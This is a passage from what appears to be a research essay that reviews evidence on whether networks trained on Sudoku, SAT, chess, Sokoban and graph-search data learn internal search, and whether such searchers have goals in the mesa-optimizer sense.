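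This may not apply to Sudoku. Phua and colleagues used only 5,000 traces, and Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has to use its history because it has no other record of the board.

### Inside SAT-trained networks

At least one transformer tests alternatives within a single pass, though on a very small problem. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network to classify 2-SAT formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each formula had up to five variables and ten clauses, with two literals per clause. The training text contained only formulas and verdicts, so the network could not write out intermediate steps before answering. It got 99.76% of verdicts right.

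The first layer collects the two literals of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and if any of them fires strongly, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can check them all in parallel. On the four-clause formula from the first section, this method would test all 16 combinations of a, b, c and d and find the two that satisfy it, in which a is false, c and d are true, and b is either true or false.

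Palumbo and colleagues checked their description by substituting it for the network's own computation up to those 34 neurons, and it matched the network's output better than its inner workings. Substituting the simplest version changed only about 0.3% of verdicts, but for about 31% of formulas that version failed to predict exactly which of the neurons would fire. A more complicated version failed on 18%.

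This method counts as search under Vendrov's definition, and it adapts to each new formula, as Wentworth's definition requires. But it uses neurons tied to particular assignments, and the number of assignments doubles with each added variable, reaching about 10¹⁵ at 50 variables. Efficient methods for 2-SAT follow chains of deductions instead, but the network could solve such small formulas without them.

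Networks with a built-in loop can do something closer to a reusable procedure. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) introduced NeuroSAT, which passes messages back and forth between literals and clauses, using the same weights for every variable and every round. It also learned only from labels marking whether each problem was satisfiable, but when it predicts "satisfiable", researchers can almost always read a satisfying assignment from its activations.

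Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *Concept Learning in the Wild* that NeuroSAT tracks what they call support. A variable supports a clause if it is the only one making the clause true, so changing its value would make the clause false. For example, if a is false and c is true, c supports the clause (a or c). Human-designed solvers use the same idea to decide which variables to change. Shoham and colleagues rewrote NeuroSAT as an ordinary algorithm based on such concepts. They also trained a simpler network on these concepts, which did equally well with 91% fewer parameters.

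In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) interpret similar networks as running an inner loop that adjusts the variables to satisfy more clauses, and training as an outer loop that adjusts the weights. This resembles the optimizer inside an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues describe. But the designers built in the loop and the links between variables and clauses, so these networks provide little evidence about what a transformer would learn from solver traces.

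### How to detect an unwritten guess

To show internal search in a Sudoku network, researchers could adapt the test suggested for the SAT example in the first section. They would probe for a step that the network hasn't written down, then patch it. Suppose a cell could be 3 or 7, and a 3 would force a 5 in a second cell and then lead to a contradiction. Just before the network guesses, researchers could probe for "a 3 in the first cell would force a 5 in the second".

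The wrong guess is the better test because everything that follows from the correct guess is also part of the solution, so a probe might only pick up the network's prediction of the finished grid. The 5 is neither on the board nor in the solution, and a network that only propagates constraints from the current board would not be expected to represent it.

If patching away the forced 5 made the network more likely to guess 3, and random patches of the same size did not, that would be good evidence that the network had tried out the 3 internally. Palumbo and colleagues' network comes closest to this standard, but it tests complete assignments and doesn't work through the consequences of a guess.

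In Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, the map forms only in layer 4 of eight, which leaves few layers to work out what follows from a guess. If other networks of this size are similar, the test should start with wrong guesses that fail after only one or two forced digits.

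## Whether the learned procedure works beyond its training puzzles

Besides looking inside a trace-trained transformer, researchers can test it on puzzles unlike those in its training data. In increasing order of difficulty, these puzzles can come from a different generator, be larger, follow different rules or be of another type.

| Change from training | Expected from a reusable procedure | Expected from shortcuts |
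|---|---|---|
| Same size, different generator | Steps remain valid, though some puzzles take more of them | Accuracy drops where familiar patterns are rare or misleading |
| Larger puzzles | More steps, each about as reliable, up to some fixed limit | Accuracy drops once a step needs a longer deduction than any in training |
| Different rules | Correct solutions if the input gives the new rules | Moves that fit the old rules |
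| Different type of puzzle | The same components work on both types | Each type needs its own training and its own components |

A network could also fall between these cases, with a sound procedure that only works up to a certain size, or shortcuts broad enough to cover nearly every formula of that size. Researchers can't change the rules for the Sudoku networks, because the input has no place to specify them.

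### Same size, different generator

A network that had to answer in one pass generalized badly beyond its training problems. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on problems that list facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. For example, if Alice is smart and everyone smart is evil, then Alice is evil. The problems took up to six steps of deduction.

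"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" tested BERT on logic problems generated in two ways. One method chose facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. The other chose the answers first and then added rules that agreed with them. Either method can produce any problem in the set, so a network that had learned to deduce should do equally well on both. After training on rules-first problems, BERT solved 95.5% of new six-step rules-first problems but only 57.3% of six-step answers-first ones. Training on both kinds helped, but accuracy on six-step problems still fell to 55.2%, barely better than guessing, when they came from a slightly modified generator.

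Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT had enough layers for the task by setting its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. They found that the trained version instead relied on statistical clues, such as the number of rules, since a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules to derive it from. They could balance the data to remove that clue, but there were countless others.

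Copying the intermediate steps worked much better in another experiment from the same year. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues trained networks to navigate mazes. Ordinary imitation trains a network only on the expert's moves, while procedure cloning also trains it on the breadth-first search behind each move. This search spreads out from the start until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. The network predicted a map of the visited cells after each round of the search and used the last map to choose a move.

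A network trained by ordinary imitation succeeded almost every time on its training mazes but never reached the goal on new layouts of the larger maze. One trained by procedure cloning reached 100% accuracy on new layouts. A third network, which learned to predict the search maps as a side task but didn't use them to choose its move, also did poorly on the larger maze. Learning the search steps seems to help only when the network uses them to choose its move.

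However, Yang and colleagues' network was helped by its convolutional design, which applies the same weights across the whole maze, and by receiving a complete map of the search so far before each prediction. A transformer trained on solver traces has to compute the current state from all its previous output.

Pan and colleagues tested such transformers on SAT. They trained networks with 70 and 160 million parameters on DPLL-style traces, using 500,000 formulas for each training set. The formulas came from three generators:

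- The random generator chose each clause independently.
- The skewed generator favoured some variables, and favoured either the plain or the negated form of each.
- The "marginal" generator produced pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not.

The pairs are meant to make statistical shortcuts fail. A rule based on the balance of positive and negative literals, for example, will nearly always classify both formulas in a pair the same way, so it gets one right and one wrong.

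On formulas with 11 to 15 variables, at least 99.11% of the network's verdicts were correct for every combination of training and test generator. Pan and colleagues also checked whether DPLL allows every step in a trace, regardless of which variable the network chose to guess. The table shows the share of formulas with a fully valid trace.

| Trained on | Tested on marginal | Tested on random | Tested on skewed |
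|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 98.66% | 98.56% | 97.02% |
| Random | 97.57% | 97.99% | 95.98% |
| Skewed | 86.06% | 91.70% | 91.51% |

This result is much better than BERT's, and the written steps are the most obvious reason. Pan and colleagues' test may also have been easier, because all their formulas had three literals per clause and between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable. Zhang and colleagues' two generators differed more, since one worked backwards from the answers. Still, simple statistics can't easily explain the near-perfect verdicts on the marginal pairs.

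### Right verdicts from invalid traces

The weakest result in the table comes from the network trained on skewed formulas and tested on marginal ones. Its verdicts were right for 99.81% of formulas, but only 86.06% of its traces were valid. Even if every valid trace ended in the right verdict, that leaves at least

99.81% − 86.06% = 13.75%

of formulas where the verdict was right despite an invalid step. Since 13.94% of all traces were invalid, nearly 99% of the invalid ones still led to the right verdict.

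One explanation is that the network works out the verdict internally and the trace only partly reflects how it did so. Similarly, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the maze networks trained by Lehnert and colleagues often wrote a correct path after an invalid A* trace. But a SAT trace with an invalid step can often still lead to the right verdict without any hidden computation.

Suppose the network writes down a guess as if it were a deduction and so never tries the opposite value. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every branch fails, so the verdict is still right. If it is satisfiable, the guessed value may be part of a solution, and the verdict can again be right. A step can also be logically sound and still make the trace invalid. For example, a network that had learned the pair rule from the first section could write "a is false" straight away, which follows from the formula but isn't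 a step of unit propagation.

Even rare mistakes can make a sizable share of traces invalid. If a trace has 50 steps and the network gets each one right 99.7% of the time, independently of the others, about 86% of traces will be free of errors. The change of generator also doesn't explain all the invalid traces, since the same network wrote invalid traces for 8.49% of new skewed formulas.

The calculation therefore shows that a right verdict doesn't require a valid trace, but not that the verdict comes from something other than the trace. Editing the traces would test this better. Researchers could replace the successful branch in a satisfiable formula's trace with a false contradiction and let the network continue. If it wrote "unsatisfiable", it would be relying on the trace. If it still wrote "satisfiable" without finding a solution again in the text, it must have worked out the answer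 internally.

### Larger puzzles

Pan and colleagues also trained networks on formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables, then tested them on formulas with 4 to 20. Accuracy dropped steeply once the formulas had more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar tokens didn't cause the drop, because the training formulas used variable numbers up to 20, though each formula contained only some of them.

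The networks' 850-token limit probably wasn't the main cause either. Pan and colleagues counted a missing verdict as wrong, so running out of space can push accuracy well below 50%. But a 20-variable formula takes at most 352 tokens, and a correct DPLL trace for one of their test formulas needs no more than about 485, so a network that followed the procedure efficiently would have had just enough room for both.

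The failure looks like evidence for shortcuts, but a transformer that really runs DPLL can have a size limit too. Pan and colleagues built one by setting the weights themselves. It represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones with one entry per literal. For the variables a, b, c and d, followed by their negations, the clause (not-a or b) is

0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0

A second list marks the literals that are not yet false. If a is true, only not-a is false, so this list is

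1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1

Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1, so only one literal in the clause can still be true. That literal is b, so b must be true. A total of 0 would mean a contradiction. A single attention head can do this calculation for every clause at once.

The hand-built network has seven layers and solved every test formula of up to 20 variables. It can't handle a 21st variable because its lists have only 40 entries. The sorting network described earlier has the same kind of limit. So failing on larger formulas doesn't prove that a network uses shortcuts.

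This defence is only partly convincing, because the hand-built network works at every size up to its maximum, while the trained ones began to fail just past the sizes they had trained on. The trained networks' vectors have at least 512 numbers, so they probably had space for a few more variables. What these networks learned seems tied to the sizes in their training data, even if it is a real procedure within that range.

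One possible reason is that the network's attention isn't sharp enough for larger formulas. An attention head that has to pick out one clause must give little weight to all the others, and a larger formula has more of them. When Pan and colleagues made the hand-built network's attention less sharp, the network made more mistakes, especially on formulas with many variables. Training on small formulas doesn't push a network's attention to become sharper than those formulas require.

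A network with a rule that works can also fail on long traces because of where tokens fall in the text. The SAT network that Phua and colleagues blocked from attending to earlier decisions solved 93.4% of formulas when they removed the earlier steps from its input, but only 28.9% when they left those steps in. It couldn't read the steps in either case. Phua and colleagues attribute the difference to the positions of the later tokens, which were further along in the text than any in training.

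Small errors also add up. In a simpler task, where a network had to confirm that it had visited all k branches of a tree, Phua and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly as

rᵏ

where r is the chance of retrieving one branch correctly. With r at 99%, the network would be right 96% of the time for four branches but only 53% for 64. Errors of this kind should make accuracy decline gradually, though. They would also have to change the verdict, which invalid steps seldom did on formulas of the training size.

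Sudoku networks can fail on smaller grids too. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on 9×9 puzzles and tested them on 4×4 grids with the digits 1 to 4. The networks run the same layers repeatedly and output the whole grid, and none of them learned from solver traces.

| Network | 9×9 solved | 4×4 solved | 16×16 solved |
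|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 63.53% | 0% | Can't accept the new digits |
| TRM | 71.94% | 0% | Can't accept the new digits |
| SE-RRM | 93.73% | 95.46% | 0% |

A 4×4 grid is far easier than a 9×9 one, so the zeros for HRM and TRM suggest that these networks learned something specific to the 9×9 grid. SE-RRM differs mainly in treating all digits alike by design, so swapping two digits in the puzzle swaps them in the answer. Much of its ability to generalize probably comes from this built-in symmetry, not from training. On 16×16 grids it filled in 51.95% of the open cells correctly, where random guessing would get about 6%, but it completed none of the 216 puzzles. Either constraint propagation that stops too early or partly correct rules of thumb would produce that pattern.

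### Different rules

The most thorough test of changed rules doesn't involve solver traces. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a single type of network on 500 sets of rules. The puzzles are 6×6 grids in which every row and column must contain the digits 1 to 6, and each set adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. Some of these rules resemble those of ordinary Sudoku, such as rules about boxes and diagonals. Others link two lines of the grid, for example by requiring row 6 to equal row 1 plus 3, starting again at 1 after 6. If row 1 is 1 4 2 6 3 5, then row 6 must be 4 1 5 3 6 2.

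The network has just over a million parameters, reuses its layers many times and outputs the finished grid. In one version, each puzzle came with a short symbolic description of the extra rules. In another, the puzzle came with two solved grids that follow the same rules, and in a third, the network had only the clues.

| Test puzzles | Clues only | Description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
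| Familiar set of rules | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| New combination of familiar rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Familiar rules never paired in training | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| New rule, with similar rules in training | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| New rule, with no similar rules in training | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

The 98.5% for new combinations is good evidence of reuse. The network reads a list of constraints that it has never seen together and finds the grid that satisfies all of them, without writing any intermediate steps. For rules from the pool, this is close to what Wentworth means by retargetable, although it could be doing so by constraint propagation alone. (Whether such a network also has a goal that someone could change is a separate question.)

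Reuse failed when a rule was really new. For the last line of the table, the training data included rules linking two rows but none linking two columns, and the network did 17.5 points worse with the description than with no information about the rules. A network that understood the description as a person would could have applied the idea of linking to columns.

Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network had come to rely on the description. Every training example included it, so the network never had to work out the rules from the clues. When they hid the description in half of the training examples, accuracy on the new column rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%.

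This makes the failure harder to interpret. To solve such a puzzle, a network has to represent the new rule correctly and find a grid that satisfies it. Even a perfect search routine will return the wrong grid if it starts from the wrong rule. The network's design may have added to the difficulty. It has separate weights for each position in the sequence, so what it learns about two rows doesn't automatically apply to two columns. Researchers could separate the two problems by probing the network for the new rule, to check whether it represents the rule correctly but fails to satisfy it.

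No published study seems to have tested a trace-trained Sudoku or SAT solver on changed rules. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) has 100 Sudoku variants with their own rules, but it is meant for general language models, and some of its rules can only be expressed in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues came somewhat closer with a set of simple video games. They trained networks on plans that a tree search had found in games without randomness, then tested them on versions that were harder or sometimes repeated the player's last action. Their method, procedure cloning, did better than ordinary imitation in every game. But the networks had copied only the final plans, not the search that led to them.

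### Different types of puzzle

In *ClassicLogic*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) trained three systems on Sudoku alone and tested them on other number puzzles without further training. The systems combine neural networks with built-in logic, so they are quite unlike a transformer trained on traces. Futoshiki and KenKen both keep Sudoku's rule for rows and columns. Futoshiki adds "greater than" signs between cells, and KenKen adds arithmetic. Kakuro has an irregular grid in which runs of digits must add up to given totals. The table shows the share of illegal moves.

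| System | Sudoku | Futoshiki | KenKen | Kakuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 6.8% | 9.5% | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| Neural module network | 15.7% | 17.1% | 31.8% | 45.5% |
| Logical neural network | 5.8% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 10.0% |

In their text, Shahid and Rothe call this result a critical failure to generalize, but in the caption above the numbers they write that the models generalize well. The systems did best on Futoshiki and worst on Kakuro, as one would expect if they had carried over the row and column rule and little else. They couldn't learn about sums from Sudoku, so some illegal moves were inevitable. The rates also don't show whether any system could solve the new puzzles.

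Transformers trained on traces have succeeded on several types of problem, but with a separate network for each. Giannoulis and colleagues trained one for Sudoku and another for their SAT variant, and Phua and colleagues used the same design for SAT, graph colouring, a block-stacking task and parsing. These results show that the training method is general, but they provide little evidence about whether a network trained on one type of problem can solve another, because each was trained on its own traces.

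Apparently no one has published a test of a single transformer trained on traces from several puzzle types. Testing Pan and colleagues' SAT networks on Sudoku would take less compute, since it needs no new training. A 4×4 Sudoku with twelve candidates left in its open cells can be written as a SAT formula with twelve variables, which is within those networks' range. The networks require three literals per clause, but a shorter clause such as (x or y) can be replaced by an equivalent pair, (x or y or z) and (x or y or not-z).

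The resulting formulas would have a regular structure that random ones lack. If a network trained only on random formulas produced valid traces on them, that would be strong evidence that it had learned a procedure that works on any formula of that size. A failure would be less informative, because the formulas could also have a ratio of clauses to variables unlike any in training.

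## Look-ahead in networks trained on chess, Sokoban and graphs

No one has yet shown that a network trained on Sudoku or SAT solver traces computes where a guess leads before outputting it. The best evidence for this kind of look-ahead comes from networks that play chess, solve Sokoban puzzles or find routes through graphs. These networks output no intermediate steps, so anything they compute about later moves must be in their activations.

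### Learning chess from the results of a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search uses both to decide which moves to explore, and Leela normally plays the move that the search visited most often.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. With one forward pass per move, it is rated over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

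Its developers trained it on games that an earlier version of Leela had played using search. In each position, the target probability for a move m was

N(m) / Σ N

where N(m) is the number of times the search visited m and the sum covers all legal moves. If the search visited a move 600 times out of 800, for example, the target was 75%. The training data doesn't show which replies the search considered or why it gave up on a move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which starts from a newer Leela network trained in the same way, describes that network as one that "only imitates the recorded search statistics".

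This makes Leela the closest comparison to the puzzle solvers. Both learn to predict what a search did, but a trace-trained network is trained on the search's steps and Leela only on its result. Anticipating a few moves should help a network predict that result. But Leela's layers also learn to predict who wins the game, so some of its look-ahead might come from that task.

### The move after the reply

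Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those the full network got wrong, because it might have been following some other line. About 22,500 puzzles remained, and many of them begin with a sacrifice.

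In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. To test whether the network uses the third move when it chooses the first, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece. They picked changes that strongly affected the full network's choice but only slightly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original board and patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time.

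In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the third move's piece from reading the square where that piece would land, so the heads could not pass on what it would attack from there. This lowered the log odds by at least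 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that takes the first move's square and predicts where the third move will land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves. The third move isn't part of the network's output, so the probe can't just be reading the network's answer, as a probe for a later Sudoku digit might.

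### Longer lines and competing lines

These experiments followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines and alternative ones in the same network. Probes could still detect the seventh move (the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played), though much less accurately than the third. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others.

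The layer-12 head also carries information back from the fifth move, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for different distances. But this head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head is more active when it doesn't. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

To test whether the network compares alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two lines of play about equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the choice between the two first moves depends partly on what would follow each. The network therefore compares alternatives, as Vendrov's definition of search requires, but only two of them.

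Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its activations down into simpler features and found the 100 that most affected each of the two moves it rated highest. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features. The network seems to score moves in parallel and mostly separately. A collection of heuristics could do this too, so the small overlap alone isn't evidence of look-ahead.

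One of Lin and colleagues' examples looks more like heuristics than search. White can checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. When they ablated a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 90.6%. A program that tried the queen move and checked the result would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

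### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

The network can also rank the correct move first at an earlier layer and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and worked out which move it would play if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which this happened.

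The look-ahead mechanism was still active in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. But the last layers favoured safer moves over the sacrifices that many of the puzzles require. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

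To check whether the training target was to blame, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these positions. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and a preference for safe moves helps in ordinary games. They conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict the network's behaviour. Leela appears to combine look-ahead with heuristics that sometimes outweigh it.

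### Taking extra time in Sokoban

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of learned planning. The team trained a much smaller network, with 1.29 million parameters, by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating a solver. The network received 10 points for finishing a level, gained 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and lost 0.1 for every step. Its three layers run three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move, so it can develop a plan over several moves.

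When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network stand still for six steps at the start of each level, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The pause helped most on levels with long solutions. It also helped on levels where the network would otherwise have pushed a box onto a target too early.

The network sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a circle before it touches a box. The extra steps lower its score but can help it avoid a push that it couldn't undo. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these circles with pauses of the same length, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

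This looks like search, but a slow heuristic might also benefit from extra time. The benefit did not correlate with the number of positions the A* algorithm had to explore, and pauses longer than six steps helped slightly less. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes that could read the network's plan, and could change its moves by editing that plan. They considered this conclusive evidence of a plan, but found no sign that the network represented two plans at once, and very little evidence in its activations that it was searching.

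Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about plans in another network of the same design. They built levels with a short and a long route for one box and edited the activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits of similar size. During training, the plans became readable at about the time the network began to benefit from pauses.

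### How the Sokoban network builds and drops a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. Fifty-nine of them store routes. For example, a high number on a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. Clearing these 59 channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

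Suppose a target is two squares below a box and two squares to its right, with no walls in the way. The network handles this in several stages:

- **Starting a route.** It marks possible first pushes at the box and possible last pushes near the target.
- **Extending it.** One set of weights extends these marks forwards from the box, and another extends them backwards from the target. They favour straight lines but can also add turns. Two routes appear, one going down and then right, the other right and then down.
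- **Choosing between routes.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins. With two equally good routes, a slight bias in the weights decides.
- **Dropping a route.** A wall produces negative numbers at the blocked end of a route. The weights that extend routes also carry these numbers back along it and erase it, which allows another route to take over.

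Ablations support this account. Both routes stayed active when the weights between the competing channels were removed. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the negative numbers in one example, the network ignored the wall.

The network therefore represents alternative routes at the same time, at least for a single box, and can backtrack without making a move. But it doesn't add up a score for each complete route. The numbers in the channels don't measure a route's length, even though the network loses points for every step. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

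In their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the network is a mesa-optimizer because it has plans, a partial model of how moves change the board, and "sort of a value function". The evidence for the plans is much stronger than for the value function.

The learned procedure also works on larger boards. The training levels were all 10 by 10, but the network solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. It helps that the network applies the same weights to every square.

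### Merging routes through a graph

Graphs provide a simpler test of whether a transformer can learn to search in one pass. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of one-way links between numbered points. The network had to name the next point on a route to the goal, without writing any other steps.

Suppose the links run 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, the start is 1 and the goal is 5. Another link runs from 1 to 6, which is a dead end. The network keeps a set of reachable points for each point in the graph, and each layer can merge two sets that overlap. In the ideal case, the set for point 1 grows like this:

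| After layer | Points on the main route that 1 can reach | How the network finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | From the link 1 → 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | By merging the sets for 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | By merging the sets for 1 and 3 |

The network does the same merging for every other point in parallel. The goal is in the set for 2 but not in the set for 6, so the answer is 2. The network never has to backtrack, because it explores the dead end alongside the correct route. The distance it can cover doubles with each layer, as in the construction by Ma and Sojoudi described earlier.

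Saparov and colleagues traced which attention steps the answer depended on and found this method in almost all the examples they checked. They did not find it in an untrained network.

Whether networks learned the method depended heavily on their training examples. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and networks trained on these did badly when it was further away. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a training set in which all distances were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer network trained on this set was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. But a network trained only on problems that needed up to 12 steps of look-ahead could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because its training problems never required the full doubling.

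### When the graphs grow

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random initializations per size and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the method fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with more parameters did not learn it more reliably. All of these networks were small, and Saparov and colleagues note that much larger ones might behave differently.

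Writing out the search steps helped only partly. Three layers were enough to continue a written depth-first search on every graph size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers can learn this task, even for graphs the network has never seen. Their proof assumes an idealized training process and a set of traces that treats all points alike, so no rule can depend on a point's number.

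Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation for some failures of this kind. They studied the simpler task of deciding which points are connected. For a simplified transformer with L layers, they proved that it can solve this task exactly when no two connected points are more than

3^L

steps apart. That gives nine steps for two layers. Training mostly on graphs within this limit leads to the exact method, while training mostly on graphs beyond it leads to a heuristic based on how many links each point has. In experiments, ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when Ye and colleagues kept the training graphs within the limit.

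The same effect may explain why the Sudoku network that Shah and colleagues trained on cells in random order did badly even on easy cells.

### Which training produced look-ahead

| | Leela | Sokoban network | Graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training signal** | How often a search visited each move, plus game results | Rewards for moving boxes and finishing levels | The next point on a correct route |
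| **Repeated layers** | No, 15 layers run once | Yes, three layers run three times per move, with memory | No, six layers run once |
| **Comparison of alternatives** | Some evidence for two competing lines | Competing routes for a box | All routes explored in parallel |
| **Range of use** | Chess, with weaker look-ahead at greater distances | Sokoban, including larger boards after changes to the network | Graphs of the training size, slightly beyond the training distance |

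For the chess, Sokoban and graph networks, the training signal depended on the results of good decisions but didn't include the steps behind them. Solver traces supply those steps, so a network trained on them has less need to work anything out internally. The CountDown experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this pattern, since their network learned to do one step of the search internally when the traces omitted it.

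Leela is the most relevant case for predictive training because it learned mainly from records of a search. The Sokoban network shows planning more clearly, but it was trained with rewards, and its repeated layers gave it time to revise a plan. It also falls under Vendrov's exceptions for recurrent networks and irregular mazes. The graph networks show that predictive training can produce an exact search method without repeated layers, but only with carefully chosen examples and fairly small graphs.

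The graph networks are also the easiest to give a new target, since each problem comes with its own goal, but they can only find a route to that goal. Leela's input can only describe a chess position, and the Sokoban network's route-extending weights encode how boxes move. Training can therefore produce internal look-ahead within a single domain, at least when the search fits into the network's layers or the network can repeat them, but none of these networks has a search routine that works on different kinds of problem.

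## Whether a network that searches also has a goal

An ordinary SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies whatever formula a user gives it, and has no preference among formulas. A network that had learned to search could be the same kind of tool. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

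By their definition, an inner optimizer has to represent an objective and compare options by it. Its behaviour should also keep following that objective in unfamiliar circumstances, as in the example of the red doors. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to serve, and by that standard even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. "Solve the Sudoku" is a fair description of what a trace-trained network does, whether or not the network represents that objective.

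### A network that marks puzzles as solved

In Kniazev and Fijalkow's traces, a special marker follows the last digit of a solved puzzle, and their network learned to write it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents a finished grid as its objective, because it could predict the marker just by checking that no cell is still open. It could also use its map of rows, columns and boxes to check that each contains all nine digits. Both methods work on every training trace, because the solver never completes a grid illegally.

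Researchers could test whether a network checks for a valid solution or only for open cells by swapping two digits in one row of a finished grid. Every cell would still be full, but two columns would each have one digit twice and another missing. A network that still wrote the marker would be checking only for open cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report such a test.

A network could check the rules without having the goal of satisfying them, just as a spell-checker can underline mistakes without correcting them. The check would work as an objective only if the network used it to choose between moves. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network does this in a limited way, since its attention heads lower the scores of digits that would break a rule. But this only compares digits by whether they are legal now, and a legal digit can still lead to a dead end. Nothing found so far shows the network comparing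 moves by whether they lead to a finished grid.

Language models can also detect a mistake without correcting it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on examples with deliberately inserted errors. In some multiplication problems, a model flagged its own mistake and then repeated it.

### Predicting the solver and solving the puzzle

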